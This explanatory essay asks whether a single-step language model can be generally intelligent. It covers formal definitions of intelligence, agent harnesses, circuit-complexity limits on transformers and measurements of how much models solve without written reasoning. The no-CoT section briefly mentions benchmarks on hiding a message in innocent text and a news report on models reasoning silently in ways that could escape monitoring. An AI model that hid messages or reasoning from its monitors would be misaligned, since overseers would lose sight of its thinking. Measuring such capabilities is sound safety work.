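# Can a single-step model be generally intelligent, or must it act over time?

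## What is a single-step model, and what counts as general intelligence?

A single-step model takes one input and returns one output. In between it makes no further observations, keeps no memory and learns nothing. A program that receives an X-ray and returns the name of a disease is a clear example, but a language model that answers one question is a more disputed one. General intelligence has no agreed definition, though most proposals involve competence across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for.

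AI researchers disagree about whether a single-step model could be generally intelligent. Some hold that general intelligence requires a system to seek information, remember what it finds, learn from results and keep a long task going. Others hold that most of the ability comes from prediction, and the rest from a short program that calls the model repeatedly. The researchers disagree partly over facts about machines, and partly because they use "single step" and "intelligence" to mean different things.

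### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Once the model is in use, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases an update.

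One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. What comes out of a language model's forward pass is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving agents, gives the procedure as a product, which in simplified notation is

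$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \pi_\theta(y^k \mid x,\, y^{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the whole reply, $y^k$ is the token at position $k$, $y^{<k}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Generating a 500-token reply therefore takes 500 forward passes, all with the same weights.

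Even a short answer is a sequence of steps, at least in a limited sense, because the model generates it one token at a time. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes this process as a very small world model. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment responds only by appending that token, so nothing outside the text affects the next state.

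The sequence can still help, because the model reads its own earlier tokens. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out and reads back before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares responses with and without one to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought opened with "sugar cube" and then justified the choice line by line, which could not improve the answer it had already given. A reasoning model went through the clues first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

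### The loop and the harness

A loop calls a model repeatedly and gives each call the results of earlier ones. The harness, which many sources call the "scaffold", is the software that runs the loop and controls what input the model gets, what information carries over between calls, and what actions the model can take. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

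Each of these calls is stateless. The harness resends the whole conversation every time, so a model that seems to remember a file from ten minutes ago has just received the file's contents again. Codex also sends back the model's private reasoning from earlier calls, in encrypted form, but other harnesses may discard it.

The record cannot grow forever because a model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. Bolin notes that this limit covers input and output combined, and that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, then continues from there. In an early version, the model wrote a summary on request.

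The weights do not change during any of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts "learning" in quotation marks because later calls go better only as a result of richer input. Continual learning would require the system to make lasting improvements from experience during use without losing its earlier abilities.

### Four meanings of "single step"

Suppose a bottling machine keeps stopping and a technician asks a language model for help. "Single step" could mean any of four restrictions on the model, and how much help the technician gets depends a good deal on which one applies.

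In the most restricted case, the model has one forward pass. It receives the fault report and a list of five possible causes and must reply with one letter. It may do this well, since symptoms that often appeared with a worn bearing in the training data will raise the probability of the letter for that cause. But if two symptoms point to different causes, it cannot write down the conflict and work through it.

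A model allowed one written answer can produce thousands of tokens before it stops. It can use them to compare possible causes, calculate whether the motor's current fits a worn bearing, and list tests in a sensible order. All its evidence about this machine still comes from the technician's report. If the report omits the motor's temperature, the model can write that the temperature would settle the matter, but it can't take the reading or respond to it.

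In a single session with a loop, the model can request the temperature, use it to drop a hypothesis, and then request the next reading. This lets it find faults that no initial report would have revealed. But it keeps no memory after the session ends. When the machine stops again on Thursday, the model has only the manual to start from, and may well order a test that was useless on Monday.

The loosest restriction lets the model act over a lifetime but not learn. The harness saves notes after each session and puts the relevant ones into later prompts, so a prompt on Thursday can include the fact that somebody replaced the bearing on Monday. But the model's weights don't change, even after a thousand repairs. A human technician with that much practice may recognise a bad bearing by its sound from across the hall, while the model has only what was written down about those repairs and fits into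 its context window.

Each restriction allows everything that the tighter ones allow. A proof that a model cannot perform some calculation in one forward pass therefore doesn't show that it cannot do so in a written answer. Likewise, a model's success in a long session is not evidence of what it could do in one pass.

### An agent's policy is a function too

It is natural to contrast a function, which turns an input into an output, with an agent, which acts over time. The formal theory of agents does not draw the line there. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use the standard set-up from reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and the agent replies with an action $a$. The agent itself is a function $\pi$, its policy, and

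$$\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots o_k r_k)$$

is the probability that it chooses action $a_k$ given everything that has happened so far. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from nearly the same definition and point out that it ignores whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, carry it over to language models, with the model's parameters as the policy and the record of the interaction as the history.

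A single-step function therefore becomes an agent, with no change to the function itself, when something calls it after every event and gives it the full history. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that chains of thought, reflection and scratchpads, which seem to add agency, only change how a history becomes text and how text becomes an action. The policy is still a map from histories to actions.

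The difficulty lies in the words "full history". Histories grow without limit and computers are finite. Abel, Barreto and colleagues therefore define a bounded agent, which keeps a finite agent state $s$ and updates it after each exchange:

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \lambda(\cdot \mid h_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The update function $u$ takes the old agent state $s$, the last action and the new observation, and returns the new state. The agent's behaviour $\lambda$ after history $h_t$ depends only on that new state. The state includes everything about the agent, including its weights and memory, so in this formalism remembering a fact and learning a skill are both changes that $u$ makes to $s$. When a language model runs in a loop, the weights in $s$ never change. Only the text is updated, mostly by the harness, which appends, cuts and summarises it.

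The state can be smaller than a transcript if it holds the right information. Suppose the technician thinks a failed capacitor is 60% likely and a worn bearing 40% likely, then gets a reading that occurs with 90% of worn bearings and 20% of failed capacitors. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a worn bearing rises to $0.36/(0.36+0.12)$, or 75%. As long as the fault does not change, that probability captures everything in the evidence that matters for the next decision, and the order of the readings is irrelevant. Chattopadhayay and Halder call such a distribution over hidden states the belief, and they restate the classical result that there is always an optimal policy that depends on the history only through the belief. Language models, as people usually deploy them, don't carry a belief from one call to the next. They have to recover it from raw text each time, and two transcripts with the same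 evidence in a different order can lead them to different actions. Truncating or summarizing the transcript makes the problem worse when it removes something the belief depended on.

This moves the argument from whether a function can be an agent to where memory and learning reside, and who supplies them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses notation that divides an agent's overall policy into a base-model policy, which chooses tokens, and a scaffold policy, which governs prompting, routes tool calls and manages memory. The paper treats the tools themselves as part of the environment.

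The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn elsewhere. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) observes that a step that pre-processes observations can count as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the optimal value function generally differs between the two. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. One of their conditions for agency is that a system adapts. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule linking input to output must change. A language model with fixed weights running in a loop closely fits that description. The paper's argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and it leaves open whether intelligence requires agency. It also does not make every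 claim about agents arbitrary, because once the boundary is specified, we can test how well the system inside it performs.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and distilled them into a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

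$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of agent $\pi$. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no short program. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment ten bits more complex than another counts about a thousandth as much.

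Time matters because some environments require an agent to remember what it did or to look ahead. Legg and Hutter describe one that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous action and otherwise gives nothing. The observations are always blank. The best strategy is simple (up, down, up, down), but it requires a record of the last move. A deterministic system that sees only the current blank observation repeats the same action forever and gets no reward, while a system that chooses by coin toss gets half the available reward on average. In a second environment, modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move.

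A system without memory therefore has a score, but it loses points in environments where the past or the future matters. Its score stays above zero because $E$ also contains environments that consist of a single question and a reward for the answer. Under this measure, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and there is no restriction on the agent's inner workings.

Because of that last feature, a function that never changes can be maximally intelligent by this definition, provided that it receives the entire past and can compute without limit. The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical construction that Hutter named AIXI. On every turn, it weighs all environments by their simplicity and by how well they fit the history so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. This rule stays the same while the history it receives grows. No real machine can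 receive the entire past or compute without limit, and AIXI is not computable even in principle, because $K$ is not. The case for systems that update themselves has to rest on what finite machines can store and calculate.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify their weighting of environments. This objection matters little to the question of acting over time, because any weighting that gives appreciable weight to environments of several steps will reward memory and foresight in them.

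### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter remark that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, bases his definition of intelligence on that contrast in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, how much experience it had and how much the test differs from what it practiced.

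Chollet makes the last of these precise. Let $H$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something (the same quantity as $K$ above), let $\text{TrainSol}$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and $\text{Sol}$ the shortest that reaches the required skill in the test. Then

$$\text{generalization difficulty} = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

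The numerator is the length of the program needed to turn the training solution into one that works in the test. A value of 0 means the simplest training solution also passes the test. Values near 1 mean nearly all of the test solution is new.

Chollet's formalism separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. The intelligent system updates itself from feedback, while a skill program is a frozen snapshot that handles situations. In Chollet's example, a training algorithm that learns games is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. Chollet calls the separation a conceptual device, and allows a skill program a working memory and some capacity to adapt within its task. So it would be hasty to take the formalism literally and conclude that the intelligence belongs to the training process and a language model with fixed weights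 is only its product. If a model learns an unfamiliar rule from examples in its prompt, it has acquired some skill during use, with no change to its weights.

This definition therefore requires learning, but it does not specify where the learning happens or require the learner to choose its observations. A sequence of training situations can represent teaching just as well as active exploration. Chollet notes that fully observable games like chess, and the ARC puzzles of 2019, need no memory from one situation to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still uses efficiency as the measure but replaces static puzzles with environments that a player has to explore.

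Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, so it is a mistake to measure all possible minds on a single absolute scale, and that tests should look for human-like ability on tasks that matter to humans. He presents his definition as a useful one among several that are valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The doubt seems fair, because a retired engineer who now learns slowly but still solves hard problems would rank oddly low on efficiency alone.

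### The 2026 cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, uses a list of faculties from psychology instead of a formula. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would give unpublished tasks for each faculty to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then plot where the system falls in the human range. Burnell and colleagues cite Chollet's work and a framework by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) as forerunners, and criticize existing efforts for gaps in coverage and weak comparisons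 with people.

Several items on this list involve duration. Memory includes prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intended action when its cue arrives, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. A system can't show this ability in a single written answer. According to a footnote on learning, many current systems learn only in training or within their context, and robust behaviour requires new knowledge and skills that last. The authors hypothesise that a system with a marked weakness in even one faculty would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

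But the framework concerns what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses, and it tests the whole system, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person counted as more intelligent when given a calculator. For example, they note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. A harness that supplies a file of notes raises the same problem for every faculty that involves retention.

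### When the disagreement is only about words

Suppose two engineers watch the system at the bottling plant, including its loop and notes, as it finds fault after fault. One says the model is generally intelligent. The other says the model is only a predictor and the intelligence, if any, belongs to the whole system. If they would make the same forecasts about how it will do on the next machine, with and without the notes, they disagree only about where to draw the boundary. The same goes for someone who says no system with fixed weights is intelligent because "intelligence means learning", and an opponent who counts learning from the prompt.

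The engineers' disagreement becomes substantive when they predict different results. One may expect that after a thousand repairs the notes will work as well as an experienced technician's practice, while the other expects them to fall behind as cases accumulate. They may also disagree about whether the model or the harness would cost more to replace. In the most restricted case, a single forward pass, they may disagree about whether some diagnoses need more computation than the pass provides, however good the weights are.

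## Which problems cannot be solved in a fixed amount of computation?

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens to each token's position, and a small network then transforms that information. The model can process all positions in a layer at once, but each layer needs the output of the one below. The designers choose the number of layers before training. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80, and it uses all of them whether the question is about the capital of France or a thousand-line wiring list. The wiring question takes more total arithmetic because it has more tokens, but the model does not perform a longer sequence of operations for it in which each depends on the one before.

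### The class TC0

Theorists work out which problems this restriction rules out by comparing transformers with circuits. In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of gates without feedback, and each gate computes a simple function of its inputs. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays below some constant however large $n$ gets, and the size grows no faster than a power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The allowed gates are NOT, which has one input, and AND, OR and MAJORITY, which can have any number. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

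These circuits can multiply two long numbers, add a column of them, or sort a list, because most of the work in these tasks can be done in parallel.

Earlier proofs showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real ones do with 16 or 32. These transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gate.

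### Following a chain of swaps

Five objects, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the contents of positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and finally 1 and 4. Following the swaps in order gives

$$ABCDE \to BACDE \to BECDA \to CEBDA \to CDBEA \to CDBAE \to ADBCE$$

so A ends up back in position 1. If we leave out the first swap and keep the other five, A ends up in position 3. The swap of positions 4 and 5 moves A in the original chain but not in the shortened one, so it seems impossible to know what a late swap does to A without working through the earlier ones. It would be much easier to say whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Every swap counts the same for that question, and the order doesn't matter.

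But several people working at once can take a shortcut by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move whatever is in position 1 to position 5, position 5 to 2, and position 2 to 1. This holds whichever objects are there, so one person can work it out while a second combines the next two swaps (1 and 3 trade places, as do 2 and 4) and a third combines the last two (1 goes to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1). When the three results are applied in order, A goes from 1 to 5, stays there, and returns to 1. Each round of combining halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

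The swap problem therefore belongs to NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of $n$. Most complexity theorists believe that no method can reduce the number of rounds to a constant. The problem is among the hardest in NC1, so a constant-depth method for it would put all of NC1 inside TC0. A constant-depth method does exist for four or fewer objects, because their rearrangements can be broken into stages in which order doesn't matter.

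The wiring list leads to a similar problem: can current get from the fuse to the motor? This is graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two points. Tracing wires one by one could take as many steps as there are terminals, but doubling works here too. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ wires leads from terminal $i$ to terminal $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

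and ten rounds are enough for 1,000 terminals. Again, nobody knows a way to do it in a constant number of rounds.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets a model perform more operations in sequence, because each new token gets another forward pass. Li and colleagues' main theorem is that if a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve it by writing about $T$ tokens before it answers. In the construction, each token records the output of one gate. To produce that token, a forward pass looks up the gate's inputs in the text so far and applies the gate. Similarly, a model can solve the swap problem by writing out the new arrangement after each swap, so that each pass has only one swap to do.

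If the number of tokens grows in proportion to $n$, the transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The swap problem is one of them, and its machine needs 120 states, one for each arrangement. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

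The theorem may require the vectors inside the network to get wider as the logarithm of $n$. The description of the circuit is stored in the network's position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, so every input length may need a different network. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four tasks. The first, modular addition, needs little depth because circuits can do it in parallel, and a single layer is enough to tell odd from even. The other three were combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On these, transformers that didn't write out steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while those that did succeeded with only a few layers. So training can find such solutions, at least when the training data include the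 worked steps.

### Repeating layers instead of writing

A looped transformer, also called a universal transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces any output. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that about $\log_2 n$ repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language and to decide connectivity. For connectivity, each repetition carries out one round of the doubling described above. This requires $n^3$ blank padding tokens in the input, where the network can keep track of every triple $(i,k,j)$.

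Writing the same number of tokens would not be enough, because a transformer that writes only about $\log_2 n$ tokens stays within TC0. If $n = 1{,}000$ and the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A constant-depth circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the model would write, and read off the answer. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, there are $2^{1000}$ possible chains, and no circuit of reasonable size can try them all. Repeating a layer has an advantage here because it passes on a whole vector of numbers at every position, while a written step adds one token.

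Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a fixed-depth network stays in TC0 when it is made wider, as long as the width grows only polynomially. To compare depth and width, they trained ordinary, unlooped transformers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects. For each network, they recorded the longest sequence on which it still reached 95% accuracy, using the best of several training runs. Their fitted curves give a length of about 23 permutations for a 6-layer network and about 310 for a 24-layer one. Each doubling of the length requires about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their theoretical construction. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network adds only about seven permutations.

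Looped transformers of logarithmic depth seem unable to solve some polynomial-time problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that these transformers cannot solve such problems unless every polynomial-time problem has a fast parallel solution. A transformer can solve them if it writes out polynomially many steps.

### One long chain and many short ones

Taking a vote over a thousand short answers from a model is faster than waiting for one long answer, because the short answers can be generated at the same time. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies voting on a version of connectivity in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two targets, so guessing is right half the time. The paper proves that one chain of polynomial length solves the problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does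 almost no better than guessing. Each short chain is a TC0 computation and counting the votes takes only a MAJORITY gate, so the whole vote is still in TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory.

This theorem establishes a gap larger than any polynomial. The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a separate argument about an abstract search procedure, which stands in for a transformer. The procedure can explore only from points it has already found, and it can look up a point's neighbours only a limited number of times. In one of the graphs, a row of $d$ junctions has two routes from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and nothing at a junction shows which is shorter. A limit slightly above the number of lookups needed to take the long route every time is nearly always enough. If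 the limit is below the average number needed when choosing at random, a run must make unusually many lucky choices, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. With 20 choices and a limit that covers only the shortest path, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a million.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested two models on graphs of this kind: a small transformer trained for the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. For both, within a range of lengths, slightly shorter chains could match the accuracy of longer ones only if the model generated many more chains. This agrees with the abstract argument but does not prove that transformers have to search in that way.

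### Running any program

In the theorems so far, the number of steps depends on the length of the input. Dale Schuurmans removed this restriction in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). A model that can read only a bounded amount of text has finitely many possible inputs, so on its own it is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read and write. Without changing the model's weights, he designed prompts that made the combined system exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

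Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini did without the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). The model appends its output to a sequence that can grow without limit, and its context window moves along that sequence. They reduced a universal machine to 2,027 replacement rules and found a prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Because they always took the most probable token, the same input gave the same output each time, so they only had to check each rule once.

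These results are about real trained models, but they require very little of the models. Gemini only had to act as a table with 2,027 entries, which a short script could do just as well. The ability to solve a particular problem comes from the program, which somebody has to write. Universality is also common in very simple systems. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off and updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. This is enough to run any program.

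The universality theorems show that a model could run a correct program if someone supplied the program and unlimited memory. This doesn't let us predict what a model will do when a bottling machine keeps stopping and the model has no program for finding the fault.

### From the theorems to intelligence

It is tempting to argue that a single forward pass stays within TC0, that some problems lie outside TC0, and that a model limited to one pass therefore can't be generally intelligent. But TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a large enough fixed network can handle every input up to a given size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that

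$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough to recognise a regular language on inputs of up to $n$ symbols. By this formula, 32 layers can follow 64 swaps and 80 layers can follow 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A person who followed one swap per second would need three days for the longer chain.

The figures for connectivity are less useful in practice. By the corresponding formula, 80 layers can handle a graph of 2.1 billion points, but only with impossibly long padding. Even 128 points, the limit for 32 layers, would take about two million padding tokens. The figures also apply to networks built for the purpose, so the number of dependent steps a general language model can perform in one pass has to be measured.

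The second premise, that the swap problem and connectivity lie outside TC0, is unproved. The relevant classes form a sequence:

$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{NP}$$

Each class contains the one before, but of these neighbouring pairs, theorists have proved only that AC0 and TC0 differ. To show that a problem is outside TC0, they would have to prove that constant-depth circuits for it need more than polynomially many gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls proving such bounds a central open problem and notes that no strong bounds are known even for depth three.

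AI systems have since proved major results close to this question without settling it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of an OpenAI model's results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates TC0 from NC1. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the result does not separate the ordinary classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

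Bounds for circuits of unlimited depth are even further from what a separation needs. Until November, the best bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the input's length. Then Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a slightly faster-growing bound in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, according to fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. A proof checker has not yet fully verified that bound. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not place the swap problem outside TC0. An ordinary computer can track swaps easily, so the problem is in P, and the separation needed is between TC0 and P.

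Experts tend to think that TC0 and NC1 differ, but they can be wrong about such conjectures. Many believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time, until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. A similarly small reduction in confidence seems reasonable for TC0 ≠ NC1. Part of the limit doesn't depend on that conjecture. Theorists have proved that the swap problem is outside AC0, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision that answers at once cannot follow swap chains of every length.

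The theorems also count a problem as solved only if the answer is correct on every input, a stricter standard than anyone applies to an intelligent system. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Likewise, a model limited to one forward pass could still work well in practice, since many practical questions involve only a few steps that depend on each other.

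People have a similar limitation. Hardly anyone could look at a list of 300 swaps and say at once where A ends up, but most adults could work it out with pencil and paper. We don't usually count the need for paper against their intelligence. A language model that is allowed to write before it answers has something like paper, so in theory it can follow long swap chains, though small errors may still add up.

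## How much do current models manage without writing out their reasoning?

Researchers measure how much a general language model can work out before it writes anything. They make it answer immediately, then check how long people need to answer the questions it gets right.

### A horizon of about three minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) gives results for 14 models working without a chain of thought ("No-CoT"), from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The full paper, *Think Fast*, came out in June 2026. The questions came from 43 benchmarks in maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and subjects related to AI safety, such as hiding a message in innocent text. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote prompts and restricted the output format so that a model could not reason in text before it answered.

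They rated each question by the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had measured times. The researchers ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after reading examples of measured times. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\log_2 t)}}$$

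Here $t$ is the human time, and the fit sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model's time horizon is the $t$ at which its success rate is 50%, which equals $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The evaluation group METR uses the same method for agents.

Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes. Models' horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days), which means it has grown by a factor of 1.44 to about 4.5 each year. METR's horizon for agents that write out their reasoning has doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which has supplied most of the gains since GPT-4.

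Because human times are uncertain, they also used a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and the length of its shortest successful chain of thought became the question's rating. They left out questions it never solved. On this scale GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and model horizons double every 437 days (341 to 571). So GPT-5.5 can answer, without writing out its reasoning, about half of the questions that took o3-mini roughly a thousand words. GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily perform 1,500 steps internally, because some of those words may have been unnecessary, and a transformer can do many operations in parallel that o3-mini wrote down one after another.

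The three-minute figure is also uncertain. Only the people had paper. Some questions test factual recall, which a large model may manage instantly however long a person takes, and this could inflate the figure. Errors in the other direction are also likely, since a model trained to reason first may do badly when forced to answer immediately. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

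Only the test questions with one-token answers restrict the model to one forward pass. Others ask for longer output or involve several turns with tools, so the model can build on what it has already written, and with several turns it also receives new information. Including these questions leaves the doubling time roughly the same, but for them the horizon measures work done without separate reasoning, which is a looser restriction than a single forward pass.

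### Mathematics without working

Ryan Greenblatt, whose research Ward and colleagues extended, looked at mathematics more closely in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80–90% of problems from well-known American competitions without any working, and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised them. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from a middle-school competition and obscure Hungarian contests. Each prompt included ten solved examples and ended with "Answer:", so that the model's next token had to begin the answer.

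Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. With the problem repeated five times in the prompt, it solved about half of those that would take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes, though the times are Opus 4.5's own estimates. One of them was to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and the model correctly answered $7 \times 5 \times 3 \times 1 = 105$. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes divisible by 11, of which there are eight.

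GPT-6 Astra has since solved mathematics problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Earlier models managed six-minute problems at most, so this is nearly three doublings. The result covers only mathematics, so it can't simply replace the three minutes measured over 43 benchmarks. Astra's architecture may partly explain the result. In an opinion column, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) writes that Astra sends an interim result through the network several times before each token. If this unconfirmed claim is true, Astra is a kind of looped transformer, and it does more sequential computation when answering at once than an ordinary network of the same size.

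### What tokens without content can supply

Greenblatt also placed filler between the problem and the answer. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. A few hundred words of lorem ipsum placeholder text worked equally well, and so did repeating the problem. To test whether the improvement came from the instructions, which told the model that it would get extra space to process the problem, Greenblatt kept them and removed the filler. The score fell back to 46%.

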